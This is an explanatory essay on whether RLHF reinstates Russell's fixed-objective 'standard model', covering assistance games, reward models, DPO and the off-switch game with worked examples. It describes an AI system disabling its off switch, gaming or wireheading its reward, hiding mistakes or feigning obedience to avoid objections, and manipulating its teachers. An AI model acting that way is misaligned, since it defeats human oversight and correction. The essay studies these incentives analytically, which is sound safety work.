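# Does maximizing a learned reward model reinstate the fixed-objective standard model?

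## What are the standard model, the assistance game and RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare the system's outputs, and developers fit a second network to predict those judgments, then train the system to produce outputs that this network scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of most leading language models have used some form of it since.

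Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* three years before ChatGPT was released. He criticizes AI researchers for building machines that optimize whatever objective people give them, because people cannot write their objectives down correctly and a capable enough machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. He proposes machines that start out unsure of what people want and keep learning it from them.

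RLHF learns from people what they want, but it also trains a system to maximize a number. Whether it belongs with the standard model that Russell criticized or with the assistance game that he and his colleagues proposed instead depends on the details of both designs and of the RLHF pipeline as developers run it.

### The standard model

AI took its idea of intelligence from a much older account of rational action. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces that account from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth century. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Russell calls the machine version of this idea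 the standard model. People supply a machine's objectives, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve them.

The objective takes a different form in each field. A route planner, or any other search program, receives a cost function and a test for having reached the goal, and looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that passes the test. Control engineers minimize a cost, typically the deviation from some desired behavior. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function $r$, which attaches a number to each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. It then learns a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

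$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The optimizer takes $r$ as given.

Russell describes such an objective as "fixed, known", which combines two assumptions. A fixed objective does not change with anything that happens while the machine acts. A known objective is one the machine is certain people meant. Russell finds the second assumption odd because in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine would know the exact state of the world or the effects of its actions. They turned to probability theory for those, but went on assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption is reasonable for chess, but much less so for recommending a medical treatment, where the wishes of patient, family, insurer and hospital are all unclear at the outset.

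Russell calls the result of optimizing a wrong objective the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish also applied to his food and his daughter. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with an example from Russell's textbook. If designers reward a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The failure comes from a sensible-looking reward function, not from poor optimization. Russell's favorite large-scale example is the social media feed that maximizes clicks and, he argues, learns to make users more predictable by shifting their preferences. That causal claim is much harder to establish than the robot's behavior.

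An off switch lets people stop a machine whose objective turns out to be wrong, but a definite objective gives the machine a reason to interfere with the switch. Suppose a robot's objective gives it 10 points for delivering a coffee, minus a little for delay, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 8 points. If it disables the switch and loses 1 point for the time this takes, it gets 9. More generally, if a goal is worth $V$ points, the probability of shutdown is $p$, and preventing shutdown loses $c$ points, a machine that maximizes its expected score does better by preventing shutdown whenever $pV > c$, whatever the person's reason for switching it off.

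Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, quotes Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies to almost any definite goal. The exceptions include a goal that shutdown would fulfill and the goal of a system like a thermostat, which can't represent its off switch or do anything about it.

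Some prominent researchers reject the argument. Yann LeCun held that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that no instinct is necessary, because staying on is a subgoal of whatever objective people build in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell granted that it might, but replied that understanding those problems gives the machine no reason to avoid them if its objective omits them. Both replies assume that the machine actually chooses its plans by their expected score on the stated objective.

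### Three principles and the assistance game

*Human Compatible* changes two words in the old definition. A machine is *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *our* objectives. Russell draws three principles from this, as guidance for designers and not as rules to program into the machine:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
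2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behavior" includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. The standard model is a special case of the new model, for situations where people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly. In all other situations the machine needs evidence about people's preferences, and Russell says the main difference between the two models is when that evidence arrives. In the new model, the machine gets it from people at run time, while the finished system is acting.

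The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone acting, assumes that the person acts more or less optimally, and infers which reward function would explain the behavior. The group saw two flaws in using this to align machines with people. The first, which is easily fixed, is that a robot that infers a person's desire for coffee could end up seeking coffee for itself. The second is that people who know a learner is watching don't behave as they would alone. They explain, demonstrate, and let the learner try.

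An assistance game therefore has two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$. Its components are:

- a set $S$ of world states, and a set of actions for each player, $A^{\mathbf{H}}$ and $A^{\mathbf{R}}$;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}})$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$ that both players share;
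- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and of $\theta$, which represents what this particular human wants. The human sees $\theta$ but the robot does not. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice, and then the game moves to the next state. Both players receive the same reward.

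The difference in what they know shows up in their policies. The human's policy maps the history of states and actions, together with $\theta$, to an action. The robot's policy maps the history alone:

$$\pi^{\mathbf{R}} : \left[A^{\mathbf{H}} \times A^{\mathbf{R}} \times S\right]^{*} \rightarrow A^{\mathbf{R}}$$

The asterisk means a sequence of any length. The robot receives the human's past actions and the state in which each was taken, but not the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning its probability for each possible $\theta$. The robot can therefore compress the history into this belief without doing any worse. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, so each human action raises the probability of those values of $\theta$ under which a person would have been likely to take it. To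 apply the rule, the robot needs a model of how people with given preferences behave, which the designers have to supply.

In an example from the same paper, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person moves first and can make two items, in any mix. The robot moves second and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples, and working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a real preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta$ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 in the first move and gains 4.1 in the second.

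Two staples followed by 90 more yield $92(1-\theta)$, while the mixed route yields 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The person should therefore mix when $\theta$ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92. The person teaches and the robot learns, without a rule requiring either, because they share a reward but differ in what they know.

A command or a correction is also a human action, so it is evidence about $\theta$. Here, deference means letting a person's present instruction, correction or veto decide what happens because it is evidence about what the person wants. The off-switch game, a very small assistance game in which a person can turn a robot off, shows when the robot has reason to defer.

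For years researchers studied assistance games only in settings not much bigger than the stationery example. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studied one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the player has. The assistant watches where the player places blocks, infers the shape of the roof, and finishes it while the player works on another part of the house.

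### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to any whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, and writing a response is its action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how RLHF differs from the usual reinforcement learning setting. The prompts come from a dataset, and in the basic setup a response does not affect which prompt comes next. A learned model of human preferences replaces the environment's reward function, and the reward is given once, for the whole response.

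The classic example is InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could continue a text but often failed to follow users' instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the model in three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses through ordinary next-token training. One copy of the resulting model becomes the starting point for reinforcement learning, and another, with its weights frozen, serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

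In the second step, for each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine responses from best to worst, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. They built it from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score. This step changes only the reward model's weights, not those of the model that wrote the responses.

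To get from rankings to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ equal to $A$'s share of their combined strength. With strengths written as $e^{r}$, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

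If the reward model gives response $A$ a score of 2 and response $B$ a score of 1, it predicts that a labeler will pick $A$ with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/10.11$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

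Training lowers a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the labeler picks $A$, the loss is 0.31, and if the labeler picks $B$, it is 1.31. The push on the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the choice the labeler didn't make, so it is 0.27 toward widening the gap in the first case and 0.73 toward narrowing it in the second. If 73 labelers in 100 choose $A$, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how often people choose one response over the other, not how uncertain either score is.

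How well this works depends on the labelers, and any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time (the match with the figure in the worked example is a coincidence). When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the new labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The team also cautioned that the scores represent the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general.

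The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score from the reward model, and training changes its weights so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers a reward of 2 to 1.77. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to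 where it started. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, which means raising the score past the point where the real goal starts to suffer. They also mixed some ordinary next-token training into the version they named InstructGPT, because performance on standard language benchmarks had dropped.

This step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, limited updates. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains that PPO trains the policy and a value network while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. The value network estimates how much reward to expect, so that a response can count as better or worse than expected. InstructGPT's third step used 31,000 prompts from customers and no human labels.

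| Step | Human input for InstructGPT | What training updates | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written responses to about 13,000 prompts | The language model | Nothing |
| Reward modeling | Rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts | The reward model | The model that wrote the responses |
| Reinforcement learning | None beyond the customers' 31,000 prompts | The policy and the value network | The reward model and the reference model |

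The pipeline worked very well by its own measure, labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF in more general terms that are easier to compare with the assistance game. They assume a human whose desires fit some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$, treat each piece of feedback as depending on that human and the example shown, with some noise, and describe the reward model as an approximation $\hat{r}_\phi$ fitted to the feedback. The unknown $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ has much the same role as the reward that $\theta$ determines in an assistance game. Casper and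 colleagues warn that this picture departs from reality in several ways, including the order of the steps. Developers often collect comparisons on the newest policy and retrain the reward model before another round of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, although most of their comparisons were of responses from models fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

The three-step recipe is now a historical baseline, though its basic structure persists. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents RLHF as the same three stages with the same objective, but developers have added a great deal to it. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, in which RLHF is one component. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate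 reward model. For mathematics and code, much of the reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer is correct. Developers still use learned reward models where no such check exists, as with tone, helpfulness and other qualities that are easier to recognize than to define.

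## In what sense does RLHF optimize a fixed objective?

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF maximizes the expected value of a given function, as the standard model does, but developers fit that function to people's judgments instead of writing it by hand. Those who think RLHF reinstates the standard model hold that this changes where the objective comes from and leaves the rest of the design alone. Their argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

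1. A system follows the standard model if people settle its objective beforehand and it optimizes that objective as given, whatever they do afterwards.
2. In RLHF, people's wishes enter through a reward model, which is an imperfect estimate of what they want.
3. Developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximize its score.
4. Neither the training step nor the finished policy treats what people do afterwards as evidence about the right reward.
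5. Therefore RLHF follows the standard model, with a learned objective in place of a written one.

Hardly anyone disputes that reward models are imperfect, or that Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a frozen reward model. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4 and whether it follows from premise 3.

### Who makes the argument

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues including Russell, comes closest to a formal treatment. It compares two designs for a system that helps people. A reward learning system has one module that works out what people want and another that acts to maximize whatever the first passes to it. An assistance system does both jobs in a single module, so its plans can include finding out more about what people want.

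Shah explained the difference on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her to ask. The crust is the same for all three. An assistance robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her, and adds the filling. A reward learning robot can't form that plan, because its question-asking module finishes before its acting module starts.

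A single module also lets the robot ask only about things its plans might depend on. If a household robot has to learn Alice's whole reward function before it does anything, it has reason to ask where she would like to hide if Martians landed. A robot that can predict its own next few weeks of work would leave that question until an invasion looked likely. It can also help while it is still learning, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when Alice starts collecting ingredients. Shah is describing robots that behave in a mathematically optimal way, and he says computing this behavior is intractable in general because the robot has to track every reward function Alice might have.

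InstructGPT's training has the two-module structure, with labelers giving all their input before the reinforcement learning step. Shah and his co-authors also show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, in which the human communicates only in the first. On that account, RLHF is related to an assistance game in which people must give all their input before the machine starts to act.

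However, Shah's distinction between how developers train a system and what the trained system does weakens this argument. He says human feedback can train a system that behaves like either design. In principle, a two-module training process could produce a policy that asks Alice about the filling. Premise 4 covers the trained policy as well as the training, so a description of the pipeline isn't enough to support it.

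Russell's own statements are mostly about when a machine learns what people want. In a 2023 lecture, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he described people in an assistance game giving commands, forbidding things and rewarding good behavior, with information about what they want "flowing at runtime". He disliked the word "alignment" because it suggests that we align the machine with the human "and then off they go". He argued that this will never happen in practice because machines will always be considerably uncertain about human preferences, and that people themselves don't know their preferences in areas where nobody has any experience yet. In the same lecture he raised a separate worry that language models, by imitating people, would pick up goals that are harmless in a person and dangerous in a machine, such as wanting power for oneself.

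Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regrets it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea of alignment as a one-time process after which people can leave the system to work by itself. He said the standard model worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot might be able to do little more than drive to the elevator and fetch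 a visitor, and people could foresee most of the consequences. In InternetUA's account, he spoke about alignment in general and did not mention reward models, so his criticism applies to RLHF only if RLHF is a one-time process of that kind.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which is widely used, says that in RLHF a human in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs the objective ahead of time. Yet the survey covers only methods where a reward model is the "sole source of information about the objective", and it recommends keeping reward learning separate from policy training. This separation lets developers train the reward model with standard supervised learning, test it on its own, and train the policy on unlabeled episodes without the agent ever having to wait for a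 person.

Both descriptions can be right because they cover different periods. Over a whole project, people can revise the objective as often as they are willing to pay for new labels. Between revisions, the policy is trained only against the current version.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

**In textbook RLHF, the reward model does not change while the policy trains.** Any error in its scores therefore persists throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit it. But a fixed reward model isn't enough to make a system an example of the standard model. As Russell noted in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, designers can in principle solve an assistance game offline, before the robot meets anyone. The robot then follows a fixed policy but still defers to people, because their behavior is one of the inputs to that policy.

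**The reward model is one estimate, with no distribution over alternatives.** This is also true of textbook RLHF. A score of 2 for a familiar kind of answer looks exactly like a 2 for an answer unlike anything the labelers saw. Developers could train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. On its own, though, this changes less than one might expect. Suppose there are several candidate reward functions $r_i$, each with probability $p_i$ of being the right one. The expected reward of a policy is then

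$$\sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_i(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\bar r(x,y)\right], \qquad \bar r(x,y) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of one averaged reward function, $\bar r$. So if the policy can't learn anything more before it acts, maximizing expected reward under uncertainty is the same as maximizing a fixed objective. Shah's definitions allow for this, since they still count a system as reward learning if its first module passes on a distribution over reward functions. Uncertainty changes what the system does only if the system gives extra weight to bad outcomes or can learn more before it acts, for instance by asking.

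**The score is the goal, not evidence about the goal.** *Human Compatible* distinguishes reward signals from actual reward, while standard reinforcement learning treats them as the same thing. In an assistance game, the actual reward is whatever the person wants. The machine never observes this directly, and a signal such as a thumbs-up is only evidence of how well it is doing. The distinction is clearest when a machine can interfere with its own signal, a problem known as wireheading. If the signal is the goal, a machine that can set its own reading to 10 should do so, but if the signal is evidence, that reading is worthless because it would be 10 whatever the person wanted.

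*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds a formal model around this idea. The agent doesn't know the true utility of the state of the world and sees only a signal, which is that utility passed through a function that may distort it. The agent uses the signal to learn the true utility function, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would try to maximize the signal.

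The distinction matters even without tampering. Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance $v$. The best estimate of quality given a score $s$ is then $s/(1+v)$. An ordinary response scores 2 with $v = 1$, so its estimated quality is 1. A bizarre response scores 5, but the reward model is unreliable for such responses and $v = 9$, so its estimated quality is 0.5. An optimizer that treats the score as the goal picks the bizarre response, while one that treats it as evidence of quality picks the ordinary one.

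In RLHF, the score is the optimizer's goal, and the only restraint is the KL penalty, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on how reliable the score is. The developers treat the score as evidence. They know that it is a proxy, so they have people compare the final model's responses, and they stop training when quality falls. That judgment is not part of the function that the optimizer maximizes. This does not show that the trained policy itself pursues the score, since a system can learn good habits from a signal without representing the signal.

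Nothing a person does at run time revises the reward. This is literally true of textbook RLHF, because developers typically don't run the reward model once the policy is in use. When a user objects to an answer, the objection changes no weights in the policy or the reward model. But it becomes part of the prompt, so it can change what the policy writes next, and this raises the most serious challenge to the argument.

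### A frozen reward that depends on the prompt

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can give a sonnet a high score when the user asks for a sonnet and the same sonnet a low score when the user asks for a bus timetable. It can also give a high score to stopping when the user says "stop". The function is frozen, but the responses it rewards depend on the current user's request, and a policy trained on it can learn to do as the user asks. Russell's coffee robot had a goal that left out the person's wish to switch it off, whereas the reward model's score takes the person's instruction into account.

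The objection becomes stronger when one writes down what a perfect reward model would compute. Let $\theta$ stand for what this user wants, as in the assistance game, let $x$ be the whole conversation so far, including any corrections, and let $u(y;\theta)$ be how good response $y$ is for a user who wants $\theta$. The ideal reward model is

$$r^{*}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(y;\theta) \mid x\right]$$

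This function returns one number and stays fixed at run time. Yet the response that maximizes it is the one a robot in an assistance game would choose if it had seen the same conversation and had one move left. A correction changes the conversation, which changes the probabilities for $\theta$ and therefore the best response. So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a frozen reward model can still reward deference.

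Real reward models fall short of this ideal in ways that bring some of the argument back. One is that they are trained on which response labelers prefer, not on how much better it is. Suppose users ask for a simpler version of a contract clause without saying what the clause is for. Response $A$ cuts it to a single line, and response $B$ keeps every condition. For 60% of users, $A$ is better by 1 point because it is easier to read. For the other 40%, $B$ is better by 10 points because they are about to sign the contract. On average, $B$ is better by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ points. But if labelers are split the same way and each picks the response they would prefer, $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Users can get the right result by adding "keep every condition" to the prompt,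 but only if they know they need to say so.

A reward model's score also depends only on the information the model receives. If a user tells an agent to stop editing files, a reward model given only the reply may score "I've stopped" the same whether or not the agent has stopped. Conditioning on the prompt trains the policy to produce whatever looked like obedience to the labelers, which in easy cases is the same as obeying. Better monitoring reduces the difference between appearing to obey and obeying, but training still favors the appearance wherever they differ.

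A subtler difference appears when the system can influence what people say to it. For example, an agent on a long task might have a fixed reward of 10 for finishing if nobody objects and 4 for stopping promptly if somebody does. Once somebody says "stop", the agent's best move is to stop. Until then, it gets more reward if nobody objects, so it has a reason to hide a mistake or to hurry. If the reward for stopping were larger than the reward for finishing, it would instead have a reason to provoke an objection.

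In an assistance game, the word "stop" matters because it can indicate that the task has gone wrong. If the person would lose 20 points when the robot finished the task, the robot would lose them too, so it gains nothing by keeping the person quiet. *AssistanceZero* presents this as a central advantage of assistance games over RLHF, saying that they remove incentives for deception by modeling the interaction with the user and the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal. This benefit requires the robot to interpret people's behavior roughly correctly.

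Textbook RLHF mostly avoids this problem, because nothing the policy writes can affect its prompts. It is more pressing for agents trained over many steps, where a user's messages arrive midway and the whole episode gets one score. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a related worry in the literature, that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimize.

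Finally, the user can't change how the reward model scores responses to corrections. Suppose someone writes, "You keep agreeing with me. Tell me what's wrong with this plan." The frozen model scores a tough answer higher if the labelers preferred tough answers to requests like this, and a gentle one higher if they preferred gentleness even then. A second complaint only adds another input to the same function. An assistance game has a similar limit, because its designers decide in advance how the robot will interpret what people do.

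### Other kinds of reward in current training

Since 2025 developers have relied on a mixture of training signals, and "fixed" applies to them in different ways. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, can do without a separate reward model because of a piece of algebra. It starts from the policy that would maximize the RLHF objective exactly, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

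$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. Developers can then train the policy directly with the loss that they would otherwise have used for the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

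In DPO, the policy is in effect its own reward model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the implied reward is 0.23, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Only the reference model and the list of comparisons stay frozen, and in the basic version the policy doesn't generate new responses in search of high scores. The first meaning of "fixed" therefore doesn't apply to DPO, and the third applies only loosely, because the policy fits the labelers' choices directly. DPO still produces a single estimate, and a user's objection at run time still changes only the prompt.

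Developers also use language models as judges, often with a rubric. For a medical question, the rubric might give points for naming the likely cause and deduct points for not mentioning an emergency. People can change this objective by rewriting a sentence, which takes far less work than collecting thousands of new comparisons. During a training run, though, one judge usually scores the policy using one set of instructions, and the policy can learn to satisfy the wording of those instructions.

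Much current work accepts this arrangement and tries to improve the judge. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI, says he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Verifiable rewards come closest to the original standard model, because people's preferences affect them only through the choice of problems and checks.

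| Source of reward | Does it change while the policy trains? | Does it represent uncertainty about what people want? | What does training push toward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook reward model | No | No | A high predicted approval score |
| DPO | There is no separate scorer, and the comparisons stay the same | No | The responses that labelers chose |
| AI judge with a rubric | Usually not | Not in a single score | A high score from the judge |
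| Checking program | No | No | Passing the check |

Russell accepts optimizing a fixed objective where people can specify it completely and correctly. Rewarding the correct final answer to an arithmetic problem comes close to that. A test suite for code usually doesn't, because it covers only the cases somebody thought of. On TalkRL, Shah gave this limitation as the reason for learning from human feedback. A handwritten reward function specifies the best behavior in every situation that could arise, and nobody checks them all, whereas with human feedback people answer questions about particular situations.

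Some researchers want to rely even less on human judgment. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes a preprint which proposes that agents with rich connections to the world could get their rewards from "grounded signals" instead of human data. Used alone, such a signal gives people less influence at run time than a reward model that takes their prompts as input.

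## What is lost when an agent acts on a single estimate of what people want?

The earlier formula for the averaged reward implies that an agent that can learn nothing more before it acts loses nothing by relying on a point estimate, a single best guess with no record of its uncertainty. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −15. On average it is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ points. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent will act whether it keeps track of both possibilities or just believes the action is worth 2.5.

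*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a case where an agent can learn more from a person who knows what they want and can stop it. The person's decision to stop the agent or let it continue is evidence about what its action is worth, but an agent that is already certain of that worth learns nothing from the decision.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, who knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$, but its payoff equals the human's. It moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

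| The robot's choice | Action is good (70%) | Action is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting beats acting by 4.5 points, all of which comes from the human vetoing the bad action ($0.3 \times 15$). In general, if the human always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

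$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The advantage of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good should therefore wait, because acting is worth 9.75 points and waiting is worth 9.9. This advantage of 0.15 points is enough to justify waiting only because the game has no penalty for it. If interrupting the human carried a penalty of 0.2 points, the robot would do better to act.

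The human can also allow good actions that the robot would have ruled out. If the chance of a good outcome falls to 50%, the action's average value is −2.5, so a robot that relies on that number alone switches itself off and gets 0. A robot that waits for the human to decide gets 5 on average.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human judges wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. With the original 70% chance, waiting is then worth

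$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 15 \times e = 7 - 11.5e$$

This exceeds 2.5 as long as $e$ is below about 0.39, so the robot has reason to defer even to somebody who is wrong more than a third of the time. A robot that is certain the action is worth 2.5 believes the human could block it only by mistake, so it values waiting at $2.5(1-e)$, and any chance of error makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain of the human's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

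With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5.85 points, but a robot that is certain of its estimate values it at 2.25. The robot therefore acts, and the human gets 2.5 points on average, a loss of 3.35 that the robot's calculations don't include.

Doubt alone doesn't produce deference, because the robot also has to treat a veto as evidence. At an error rate of 10%, the human vetoes the action 34% of the time. If a faulty power supply cut out just as often, at random, letting it do so would be worth only $0.66 \times 2.5 = 1.65$ points, and the robot would do better to fix it. When the robot's average estimate $\mu$ is positive, the advantage of waiting over acting splits into two terms:

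$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}(U, A) - \mu\,P(\text{veto})$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the human lets the action go ahead and 0 otherwise. The covariance measures how well the human's decisions track the action's value, and the other term is the value that would be lost if the vetoes were random. In the example, this gives $4.2 - 0.85 = 3.35$. For a robot with a point estimate, $U$ is a constant and the covariance is zero, so only the loss remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version of this formula for normally distributed beliefs, in which the first term is proportional to the variance of those beliefs.

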